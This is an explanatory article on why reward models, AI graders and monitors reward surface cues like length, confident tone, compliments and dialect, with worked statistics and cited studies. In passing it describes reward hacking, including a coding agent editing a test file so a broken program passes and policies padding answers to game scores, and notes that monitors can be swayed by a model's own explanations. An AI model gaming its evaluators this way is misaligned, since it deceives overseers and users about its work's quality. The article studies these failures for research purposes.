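# Predictive but illegitimate cues in reward models, AI graders and monitors

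## How reward models, AI graders and monitors come to use surface cues

Companies that build AI language models need far more judgements of the models' output than people can supply. Training requires a large number of responses to be judged, and an AI agent working on a company's computers acts faster than a person can follow. So developers hand most of the judging to other AI systems. The three main kinds of automatic evaluator are reward models, which score responses during training; AI graders, which are language models instructed to mark or compare answers; and monitors, which watch a working AI system for misconduct.

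An evaluator can only respond to what it can detect, and much of that is superficial. A cue is any measurable property of a response or transcript on which a verdict may depend, such as a word count, a hedging phrase or the presence of a footnote. Some cues correlate with human approval without making a response better, and evaluators often reward them anyway. Among these cues, researchers have focused most on the length and formatting of a response, confident wording, citations and references, and an AI system's own account of its reasoning.

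### What each evaluator reads, and what its verdict does

Developers typically make a reward model by changing a language model to output a single score instead of text, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The reward model reads a prompt and scores one response to it. Developers mainly use these scores in training, where a higher score marks a response that the model being trained should produce more often.

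An AI grader is a language model that reads instructions, a question and one or more answers, then writes a verdict as text, often with an explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of AI graders, describes three formats: choosing between two answers, scoring a single answer, and scoring with a reference solution. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts graders by input (one candidate, a pair or a longer list) and output (a score, a ranking or a selection). Developers use the results to rank models, to filter training data and sometimes as the training reward.

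The case for trusting AI graders is that they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. That is a good result, but the answer people prefer may not be the correct one.

A monitor can be a language model that reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, as described in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes on the way to an answer or an action. A monitor may also read activations, the numbers a network computes internally, which OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists alongside actions and chain of thought. The monitor's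 verdict is an alarm, which can block an action before it does harm or, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), trigger automated safeguards or a human review. A missed alarm can have serious consequences because, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

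### From comparisons to a trained policy

The clearest way for a cue to enter an evaluator is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a model on people's judgements of its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. Classic RLHF has three steps.

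First, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The resulting dataset consists of triples, each containing a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Much of this method's appeal is that annotators don't have to give numerical scores.

Second, developers fit a reward model to those choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

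P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. Then σ(2.0 − 1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and equal scores always give 50%.

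If someone pads B with sentences that repeat what it already contains, and the reward model adds 1.5 points for the extra length, B's score rises to 2.5. The difference is now −0.5, and A's chance falls to 38%. The model now predicts that B will be preferred, even though A is unchanged and B contains no new information.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people chose. If the annotator chose A, a prediction of 73% for A gives a loss of 0.31, and a prediction of 38% gives a loss of 0.97. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression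 on reward differences, the same method that a bank might use to predict defaults from borrowers' records.

Third, developers use the scores to train the policy, the model that produces the responses, or to choose among its responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

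For the two responses above, best-of-N with N = 2 always keeps A without the padding and always keeps B with it. The 38% doesn't affect the choice, because selection depends only on which score is larger. A small length bonus can therefore mislead best-of-N, even if it only shifts the prediction of which response people would prefer.

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how far training has shifted the policy from its starting point towards one response over another. DPO's loss has the same logistic form as a reward model's, so it has the same problem with surface cues.

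### Approval and quality

A customer hires a plumber to fix a leak under the sink. The plumber arrives on time, explains the job confidently, wipes down the counter and leaves. The customer gives five stars, but three weeks later the joint behind the cabinet fails. The customer honestly rated everything they could observe, but they could not observe the state of the joint. Plumbers who leave a tidy counter may well do more careful work on average, but wiping the counter does not make the joint more secure.

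Approval is the judgement people give, such as the five stars or the choice between two responses. Quality is how well the response serves the purpose of the evaluation, which here is a dry cabinet. Approval measures quality imperfectly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under written instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. One of them may reward a confident answer that is wrong, because checking a claim takes more effort than noticing that it sounds confident.

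A reward model is trained only on which response was chosen, and the fitting procedure has no way to include the reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as an ambiguity in each training example, because the label records which response won but not which qualities decided the choice or how much each one mattered. The model has to compensate by pooling patterns across many similar examples.

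Consider a crude reward model that can detect only which response is longer, fitted to comparisons in which the longer response wins 60% of the time. Its only parameter is b, the bonus for being longer. With b = 0, the model predicts 50% for every pair and has an average loss of 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when σ(b) = 0.6, which gives b ≈ 0.41. The fit would produce this same bonus whether annotators were swayed by length itself or never noticed it and the better-informed responses tended to be longer.

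More data of the same kind leaves the bonus where it is. A million comparisons with the same 60% yield the same 0.41, only with more decimal places that one can trust. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, state the general version for DPO, using a simplified policy in which each feature of a response has a weight. They divide features into core ones, on which the preference really depends, and spurious ones, which merely accompany it. Two mechanisms put weight on the spurious kind:

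- The spurious feature may differ on average between winners and losers, in which case it predicts the winner directly.
- It may also correlate with a core feature and pick up some of that feature's predictive power. If thorough answers are usually long, length collects part of the credit that thoroughness earned.

Both depend on the distribution that the comparisons came from, and collecting more comparisons from that distribution changes neither. The proofs assume a much simpler model than any deployed system, but the conclusion that a larger sample doesn't fix the problem does not seem to depend on that simplification, since it holds even in the one-number model above.

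A real reward model can detect much more than length, but it may still rely on surface cues, because neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under a condition on the features, an idealised network learns the spurious feature faster than the core one early in training, and the spurious feature's influence remains visible later. That work concerns deep learning in general rather than reward models. But counting words is clearly easier to learn than checking a derivation, and the two often favour the same response in the training data.

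A reward model that uses predictive surface cues is doing what it was trained to do. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies a reward model trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork-Reward-Preference, describes the model as exploiting surface cues that do predict the chosen response in that data. Ignoring those cues would increase the model's loss. However well a cue predicts approval, it is illegitimate if the purpose of the evaluation gives no reason to reward it. A policy trained against the scores can learn to produce more of the cue without producing more of whatever the cue used to accompany.

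### How graders and monitors pick up similar habits

An AI grader may be a general-purpose model that a developer has prompted to grade but never trained on preference pairs for that role. Zheng and colleagues still expected such graders to resemble human raters, because developers had already trained the underlying models on human approval through RLHF. If that training passed on people's good judgement, it could also pass on their weakness for a confident tone.

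A grader's habits can also predate RLHF. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines where language models get human-like cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text, and then through finetuning on examples of instructions and good replies. The researchers finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, once on their own datasets and once on each other's, repeated every run with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only finetuning data. The models were small by current standards, and the tests covered decisions rather than the grading of answers. Still, the result makes it plausible that a grader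 learns some of its biases from ordinary human text, where references and a confident tone often do accompany knowledge.

A third way graders can come to use surface cues is through tuning for grading. Li and colleagues describe some graders that developers train on human verdicts and others that they train on verdicts or critiques written by a stronger model. In the second case, no person compares the answers, and the grader can pick up the stronger model's biases along with its skill.

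Another cause is the difficulty of checking answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the failures to 3 of 20. A grader that does not work out the answer itself has to rely on surface cues in the text it reads.

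Those are old models, and graders have changed since. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two graders from 2024 and five from 2026. They changed one cue at a time and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that vary when the same question is simply repeated. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older graders, and at most 6 in 100 for the newer five. The newer graders also penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. But their reactions to emotional tone and citations have not weakened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models simply outgrow the problem. The rewritten answers may differ in more than the intended cue, so some changed verdicts could be reasonable.

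Retraining a model to judge can increase its reliance on a surface cue. The same study tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 verdicts in 100 when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. Two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 in 100. The experiment could not isolate which part of the conversion caused the increase.

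The probabilities also showed effects that a count of changed verdicts misses. For several cues, including tone and citations, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. Such a shift is harmless when ranking two answers but not in training, where the probability itself serves as the reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns more generally that a policy trained on a grader's scores may learn to exploit the grader's biases instead of improving its answers.

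Monitors are prone to using surface cues for much the same reasons. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to watch another as typical, and monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor has been through the same pretraining and the same training on approval as any grader. This suggests that it shares graders' habits, but the strength of each habit needs to be measured case by case. A monitor that reads activations may instead be a small classifier, which engineers fit to examples labelled as misconduct or normal work. As in the argument about the length bonus, the classifier will use whatever separates the two sets of examples, including accidents of how someone collected them.

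Much of the evidence available to a monitor comes from the model being monitored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than reading its actions and outputs alone, which is why developers want monitors to read it. But a monitor that has learned to associate careful explanation with good conduct may judge an action more favourably just because the model explained it carefully.

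## What makes a predictive cue illegitimate

The one-number reward model learned the same length bonus whether annotators liked length itself or the information that tended to come with it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how a cue relates to quality, and we can't learn that from how well the cue predicts approval.

### Four relations between a cue and quality

Suppose a user asks an AI system how many months it will take to repay a loan. Four properties of the answer might each predict that people will prefer it:

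- The number of months is correct. Correctness is part of what makes this answer good.
- The system checked its result against the payment schedule before replying. Checking catches mistakes, so it produces quality.
- The answer is long. Longer answers more often explain how the interest works, so length is evidence of quality, but adding words doesn't add an explanation.
- The answer opens by complimenting the user on a smart question. People enjoy this, but suppose that wrong answers contain compliments as often as right ones. Then the compliment predicts approval alone.

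An evaluator should reward a correct number and has no reason to reward a compliment. It should credit a check if it can distinguish a real one from the sentence "I have verified this", which takes no work to write.

Length is harder to classify as legitimate or illegitimate. It may be useful evidence for an evaluator that only estimates quality, but the purpose of the evaluation gives no reason to reward length itself. Similarly, a thermometer helps a doctor find out whether a patient is ill, but cooling the thermometer wouldn't treat the patient. A reward model can't use length as evidence without also rewarding it, because its estimate of quality is the reward.

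One cue can have several of these relations at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) describes length as contributing to quality directly, by making a response more comprehensive, while also reflecting hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The relation can also change with the task, since a compliment may be the whole point of a birthday message.

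### A cue can cause approval and still be illegitimate

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses the example of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. If 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" is a good predictor of a happy reviewer. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change what the reviewer thought of the meal.

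Many illegitimate cues are not spurious in this sense. Suppose an experimenter takes pairs of identical answers, adds a compliment to one answer in each pair at random, and finds that people choose the complimented version 60% of the time. The random assignment rules out a hidden third factor, so the compliment causes approval. A reward model that adds points for compliments has therefore learned a real cause of human approval.

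The compliment is still illegitimate, because it raises approval without improving the answer about the loan.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined what researchers use instead. They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with open-access text and at least one citation. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 relevant ones, and added 16 that those papers often cited. From these 65 papers they identified four grounds on which researchers object to a correlation. They then applied the same scheme to the 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, for a total of 287.

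| Ground | What a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Correlations that hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Correlations that are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that cause no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person doing the task would use | 53 (18%) |

Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. A paper could rely on several grounds, so the counts add up to more than the number of papers. Most of this literature concerns image and text classifiers rather than evaluators, so the percentages may not hold for research on reward models.

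A cue can be legitimate on some grounds and illegitimate on others. For a filter that detects abusive comments, the word "gay" is predictive because minority groups receive a lot of online abuse. Bell and Wang describe that kind of link as true and stable, so the filter may use the word on grounds of generalizability. The word is illegitimate on grounds of relevance, because mentioning a group is not abuse. Harmfulness also counts against it, because the filter would remove innocent comments by and about gay people. It is unclear whether using the word is human-like, because a careful moderator would read the whole sentence but a hurried one might react to the word.

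Human-likeness is an especially poor guide to whether a cue is legitimate when an evaluator learns from human choices. People respond to compliments and confident wording, so a model that rewards these cues is behaving like a person.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what a developer or user intends. Someone therefore has to state an evaluator's purpose before anyone can call a cue illegitimate. Judging a cue against that purpose is closest to asking whether it is relevant, though a relevant cue can still be ruled out if using it would cause harm.

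### A formal definition, and what it depends on

Lamparth and colleagues offer a precise definition. Let x be the prompt, y the response and R(x, y) the true reward, meaning the response's actual quality rather than its rating. Let φ₁, …, φ_K be a list of measurable features, such as length or confidence. Feature φᵢ is spurious if, on the audit set (the fixed collection of responses used for measurement),

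E[R(x, y) | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] = E[R(x, y) | x, every φⱼ with j ≠ i]

E stands for the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, once you know the prompt and all the other features, learning φᵢ doesn't change how good you expect the response to be. Lamparth and colleagues call any other feature structurally relevant.

In a small example with 100 answers to one prompt, an answer has quality 1 if it contains a necessary step and 0 if it doesn't.

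| | Contains the step | Lacks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 45 | 5 |
| Short | 5 | 45 |

If length is the only feature on the list, it is structurally relevant, because average quality is 0.9 for long answers and 0.1 for short ones. Adding "contains the step" to the list makes length spurious, even though the answers haven't changed, because answers with the step have quality 1 and answers without it have quality 0, regardless of length.

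Whether length is spurious also depends on the audit set. If the set has 25 answers in each of the four cells, average quality is 0.5 for both long and short answers, so length is spurious even if the step is not on the list.

The definition fails on a third audit set, in which all 50 long answers contain the step and none of the short ones do. Each property then predicts the other perfectly, so neither adds information once the other is known. The formula therefore classifies both as spurious, even though the step is the only property that matters. To avoid such cases, Lamparth and colleagues assume that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. They admit that this assumption is fragile for ordinary language, since a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks.

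Real responses resemble the first audit set more than the other two. Length carries some information about quality, so the definition will often classify it as structurally relevant, even though it is the cue that developers most often try to remove. Lamparth and colleagues accept this as the result of a cautious definition, one that will miss some harmful reliance on a cue rather than raise false alarms. Preference data also don't reveal R, so nobody can fully verify the classification from them. In practice, developers who set out to remove a feature have already declared it spurious.

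### Defining the problem by changing one thing

Another approach is to change the cue and see whether the evaluator's output changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. For the loan answer, Z might be the presence of a compliment, and an invariant evaluator would give the same score with or without it. Invariance is a requirement on the evaluator, whereas the previous definition classifies a feature. It also leaves the choice of Z open. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious in a given problem.

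Translation allows such a test because it can change an answer's language while keeping its meaning. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared scores for the same content in different languages. On a 1-to-5 scale, AI graders' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Reward models showed a similar pattern and scored English lowest. None of these evaluators would count as invariant to language.

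Comparing the scores of existing long and short responses is not an adequate substitute for editing their length, as Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Suppose an evaluator passes half of the long responses and half of the short ones. Length may have no effect on any verdict. But it is also possible that half of the responses would pass only if they were long, and the other half only if they were short. Changing the length would then reverse every verdict, yet the pass rates would look the same. They prove that invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that no set of independences limits how often verdicts would change.

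They also prove that if every property of the input depends causally on Z, then in almost all models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictor is one that always gives the same output. The test is therefore useful only when an edit can change Z without changing everything else. If making a response longer alters everything else about it, for example, complete invariance to length would generally require giving every response the same score.

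### Three hard cases

When a longer answer contains a necessary step, the formal definition can classify length correctly if the list of features includes that step. The counterfactual test works if the editor shortens the answer by removing filler. If the editor removes the step, the score should fall, and requiring it to stay the same would penalize an evaluator for good judgement. Both approaches require someone to identify the step first.

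If a user asks for a table comparing three phone plans, the table is part of the answer's quality, even if tables add nothing to most other answers. The formal definition takes the prompt into account, so it can reflect this difference. But it gives each feature one label for the whole audit set, so a handful of requests for tables is enough to make table formatting count as structurally relevant throughout. Complete invariance to formatting has the opposite fault, because the evaluator would have to give a table and a paragraph the same score even when the user asked for a table.

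A better rule rewards formatting only when the request calls for it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) teaches reward models a related condition by pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses and labeling the result a tie. A model that had learned to reward bullet points in general is then trained on examples in which they earn no advantage, because the content is irrelevant to the question.

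**Dialect that predicts ratings.** If raters look down on a dialect, it predicts low ratings and may well cause them. If we replace R in the formal definition with ratings, the raters' prejudice makes the dialect structurally relevant. The dialect is spurious when R is quality, as long as versions in different dialects with the same meaning serve the user equally well.

There is evidence that evaluators respond to dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models gave tweets in African American Vernacular English lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones than tweets in Standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from a public benchmark, before and after translating the text into the same dialect, which the paper calls African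 American Language. After translation, the models agreed with the benchmark's preferences less often, by an average of 4 percentage points. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the response that gave out the PIN when the exchange was in the dialect.

The direction of the bias depends on how one measures it. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher when a program did the translation, but only six did so on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Speakers of the dialect rated one stage of the automatic translation only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalizing awkward writing as well as dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested how reward models score individual words and found that they mostly favoured words exclusive to the dialects it tested.

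Dialect also shows why a cue's relevance may not be enough to make it legitimate. Suppose the dialect answers in an audit set happen to contain more factual errors. Dialect is then evidence of quality unless accuracy is also included as a feature. But a correct answer in the dialect would lose points for mistakes in other answers, which is a good reason to forbid the cue even where it helps prediction. Dialect can still be a legitimate cue for some purposes. A user who writes in African American Language may want a reply in it, and a teacher marking an exercise in formal English has a reason to look at dialect.

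### Ellis Page's essay grader

The distinction between a cue and quality is much older than reward models. In the 1960s the education researcher Ellis Page ran Project Essay Grade, an early attempt to grade school essays by computer. He coined two terms in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

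Page's method resembled how developers now fit a reward model. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by high-school students, and a computer measured 30 proxes in each essay. A regression then weighted the proxes to predict the teachers' ratings. Essay length had a correlation of 0.32 with the ratings, the number of commas 0.34 and the variation in word length 0.53. The weighted combination of all 30 had a correlation of 0.71. In a test on essays by other students, the computer's grades matched the teachers' about as closely as the teachers' grades matched one another.

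The program achieved this while largely ignoring word order. Shuffling an essay's words would have left many of the measurements, and presumably much of the grade, unchanged.

Page also distinguished between simulating human ratings and analysing what was truly in an essay. But the first trial used the teachers' overall ratings as the trins. This defined quality as approval, so a high correlation could show only that the proxes predicted approval. Decades later, Education Week (1995) quoted Page as saying that the goal was to measure the trins but that "the 'proxes' do a good job". That may have been true for students who did not know that a computer was counting their commas.

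### Why courts exclude relevant evidence

American courts have rules for information that is useful but likely to mislead. Under the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. According to the official notes, relevance is a relation between a piece of evidence and something to be proved, not a property of the evidence. Rule 403 still allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. Unfair prejudice, according to the notes, is a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis.

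In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to Johnny Lynn Old Chief, who was charged with having a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, but the prosecutor refused and showed the jury the record, which described an assault causing serious bodily injury. The Court held, five to four, that the trial judge should have excluded the record. It was relevant, but his admission would have proved the same point without inviting jurors to convict him for being violent. The opinion quotes a 1948 decision on why courts exclude evidence of bad character, which "is said to weigh too much with the jury".

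The Court's point that the value of a piece of evidence depends on the available substitutes also applies to evaluators. A grader that can check directly whether an answer explains the interest on a loan gains little from knowing the answer's length. The same evidence can also be proper for one purpose and improper for another. Rule 404(b) forbids using a past crime to argue that a defendant has a criminal character, but a judge may allow it as proof of identity or motive. Likewise, a grader can properly use a word count to check whether a response exceeded a 200-word limit, even if it shouldn't treat the count as proof of thoroughness.

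An evaluator's problem is harder than a court's in two ways. A judge can keep a document from the jury, but a developer can't easily hide a response's length from a model that has to read it. Defendants can't rewrite their criminal records, whereas a policy can write longer responses whenever length raises its reward. Courts admit relevant evidence by default, but an evaluator used in training has good reason to be stricter.

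### Random error and reward hacking

An evaluator can be wrong without relying on any cue. If an AI grader gives different verdicts when asked the same question again, averaging many runs will remove much of the variation. Averaging does not remove a bonus for length, because the longer response gets the bonus every time. A policy can learn to exploit that bonus, but not errors that favour no particular kind of response.

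Some consistent errors are not predictive cues either. The higher scores for Hindi and Hebrew are consistent, but language would be a predictive cue only if people also preferred those versions. Otherwise the evaluators have a bias that human approval doesn't explain.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving its work. An illegitimate cue can distort a grader's verdicts before any policy trains on them. If a company ranks ten finished chatbots with a grader that gives compliments extra credit, the most flattering chatbot may come first, even though none of them trained on that grader's scores. Reward hacking can also occur without a cue that people like. A coding agent that edits a test file so that its broken program passes is exploiting a flaw in the scoring procedure, which works whether or not raters like the edit.

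According to Lamparth and colleagues, existing definitions of reward hacking concern whether optimizing a given reward leads to an acceptable policy. These definitions don't cover editing the reward so that it relies less on a specific feature. A developer who penalizes length therefore can't use them to tell whether the penalty removed the problem or moved it to another cue, such as confident wording.

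## Why a cue can stop predicting quality once models are trained on it

If longer answers really are better on average, forbidding an evaluator to use length looks wasteful. The argument for using length, or any other predictive cue, runs as follows:

1. Among the responses that people have judged, the cue correlates with quality.
2. An evaluator that uses the cue therefore estimates quality more accurately than one that ignores it.
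3. A more accurate evaluator picks better responses.
4. A policy trained on a more accurate evaluator's scores becomes a better policy.

A cue can predict quality fairly well as long as the responses stay the same. It can stop predicting quality when it is used to train a policy rather than to pick among existing responses, because training changes the responses.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

Suppose that the length of a response is the sum of two parts:

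length = quality + padding

Better answers are longer because they explain more, and padding is everything else that affects length. Let quality and padding be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). A negative length means a response is shorter than usual.

Length then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and the longer of two random responses is better 75% of the time. Selecting the longest of 16 responses raises quality by 1.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for selecting on quality itself. That gain is large enough that a developer with no better evaluator could reasonably select by length.

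The result depends partly on the assumption of a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies measures that equal a goal plus an independent error. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, that correlation turns negative, and stricter selection makes the winner worse. This might happen in a pool where a few responses repeat one sentence thousands of times. In practice, quality and padding may not be independent, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that such a dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare.

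Real reward models can fail in ways the example doesn't show. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate its choices. They then optimized responses against the smaller models by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Adding normally distributed noise to quality can't produce a fall, so something else must have gone wrong. Their largest best-of-N experiment drew 60,000 responses, a much stricter selection than best-of-16, but it shows that too much selection can lower the large model's score even when the policy never changes.

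### When the policy can add padding

Now suppose training makes the policy's padding vary three times as much, while quality varies as before. If s is the standard deviation of padding, the correlation between length and quality is ρ = 1/√(1 + s²). The longer of two responses is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and choosing the longest of 16 responses raises quality by 1.77ρ on average.

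| | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length with quality | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Longer response is better | 75% | 60% |
| Gain from best-of-16 by length | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Gain from best-of-16 by quality | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Length has become a much weaker cue, though nobody has altered the evaluator.

Training can also raise the average amount of padding. Suppose improving quality by one unit takes five units of effort, and adding one unit of padding takes one. With ten units of effort, the policy can add two units of length by improving its answers or ten by padding them. *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that when effort is linear like this, the best response to a linear score is to put all of it into the feature with the most reward per unit of effort. So length rises by ten units and quality stays the same.

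A training algorithm reinforces whatever already raises the score. A policy can add a paragraph to any response, but giving a better answer may require knowledge it doesn't have.

A developer who tests the cue only on new responses could easily miss the problem. If every response gains ten units of padding, the correlation between length and quality among the new responses is still 0.71, and the longer of two new responses is still better 75% of the time. The problem appears only when someone compares new responses with old ones, because the new response is almost always longer but is better only half the time.

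Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a correlation breaks down under optimization pressure. Its popular version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

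One example is a traffic simulation. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But simulated self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps sat still.

They also tested language models, again with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training it on a smaller reward model cut the score to 9.16 when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but raised it to 16.94 when there was a well-tuned one. An imperfect reward can therefore still be useful if the policy's responses stay similar to those on which the correlation held. The padded responses wouldn't count as reward hacking under this definition, since their quality never fell, but users would have more to read for no benefit.

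### Accurate evaluators can be poor teachers

Even without padding, a reward model that is good at picking responses can be poor for training. Suppose it ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. Best-of-N would always keep the best response, because only the order matters, but reinforcement learning would get very little signal, because it depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can for this reason improve a policy far more slowly than a quite inaccurate one.

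Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in practice in *RewardBench 2*. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, accuracy helped to identify the poor ones, but all the decent ones gave similar results, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy. These results undermine the assumption that a more accurate evaluator produces a better policy, although the experiments weren't about surface cues.

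Whether a cue is legitimate depends partly on how the developer will use the evaluator's judgments. Length may be an acceptable cue for sorting a fixed pool of responses but harmful when the same evaluator, with the same accuracy, provides a training reward. It isn't always obvious in advance which use an evaluation will have. A public ranking of chatbots starts as a way to sort finished systems, but it works like a training reward once companies tune their next models to climb it.

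### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes improvement, which changes the outcome a scoring rule is meant to predict, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. In its example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who learn of this contribute more. The extra contributions are improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute.

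Formally, let Y be the outcome and f the scoring rule. The improvement that f brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y before]

Miller and colleagues say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. For the padded responses I(f) is zero.

Developers generally can't distinguish the two from recorded data. In the example, quality causes length. Suppose instead that writing more makes an answer better, perhaps because the policy works through the problem as it writes. If length has a variance of 2, and quality is half of length plus independent normal noise with a variance of 1/2, then quality again has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.71 with length. In fact, the two cases have exactly the same joint distribution of length and quality, so a developer couldn't tell which one is real from any number of recorded responses. Yet adding two units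 of length would raise quality by one unit in the new case and leave it unchanged in the original. To find out which case is real, someone has to lengthen some responses and check whether they get better.

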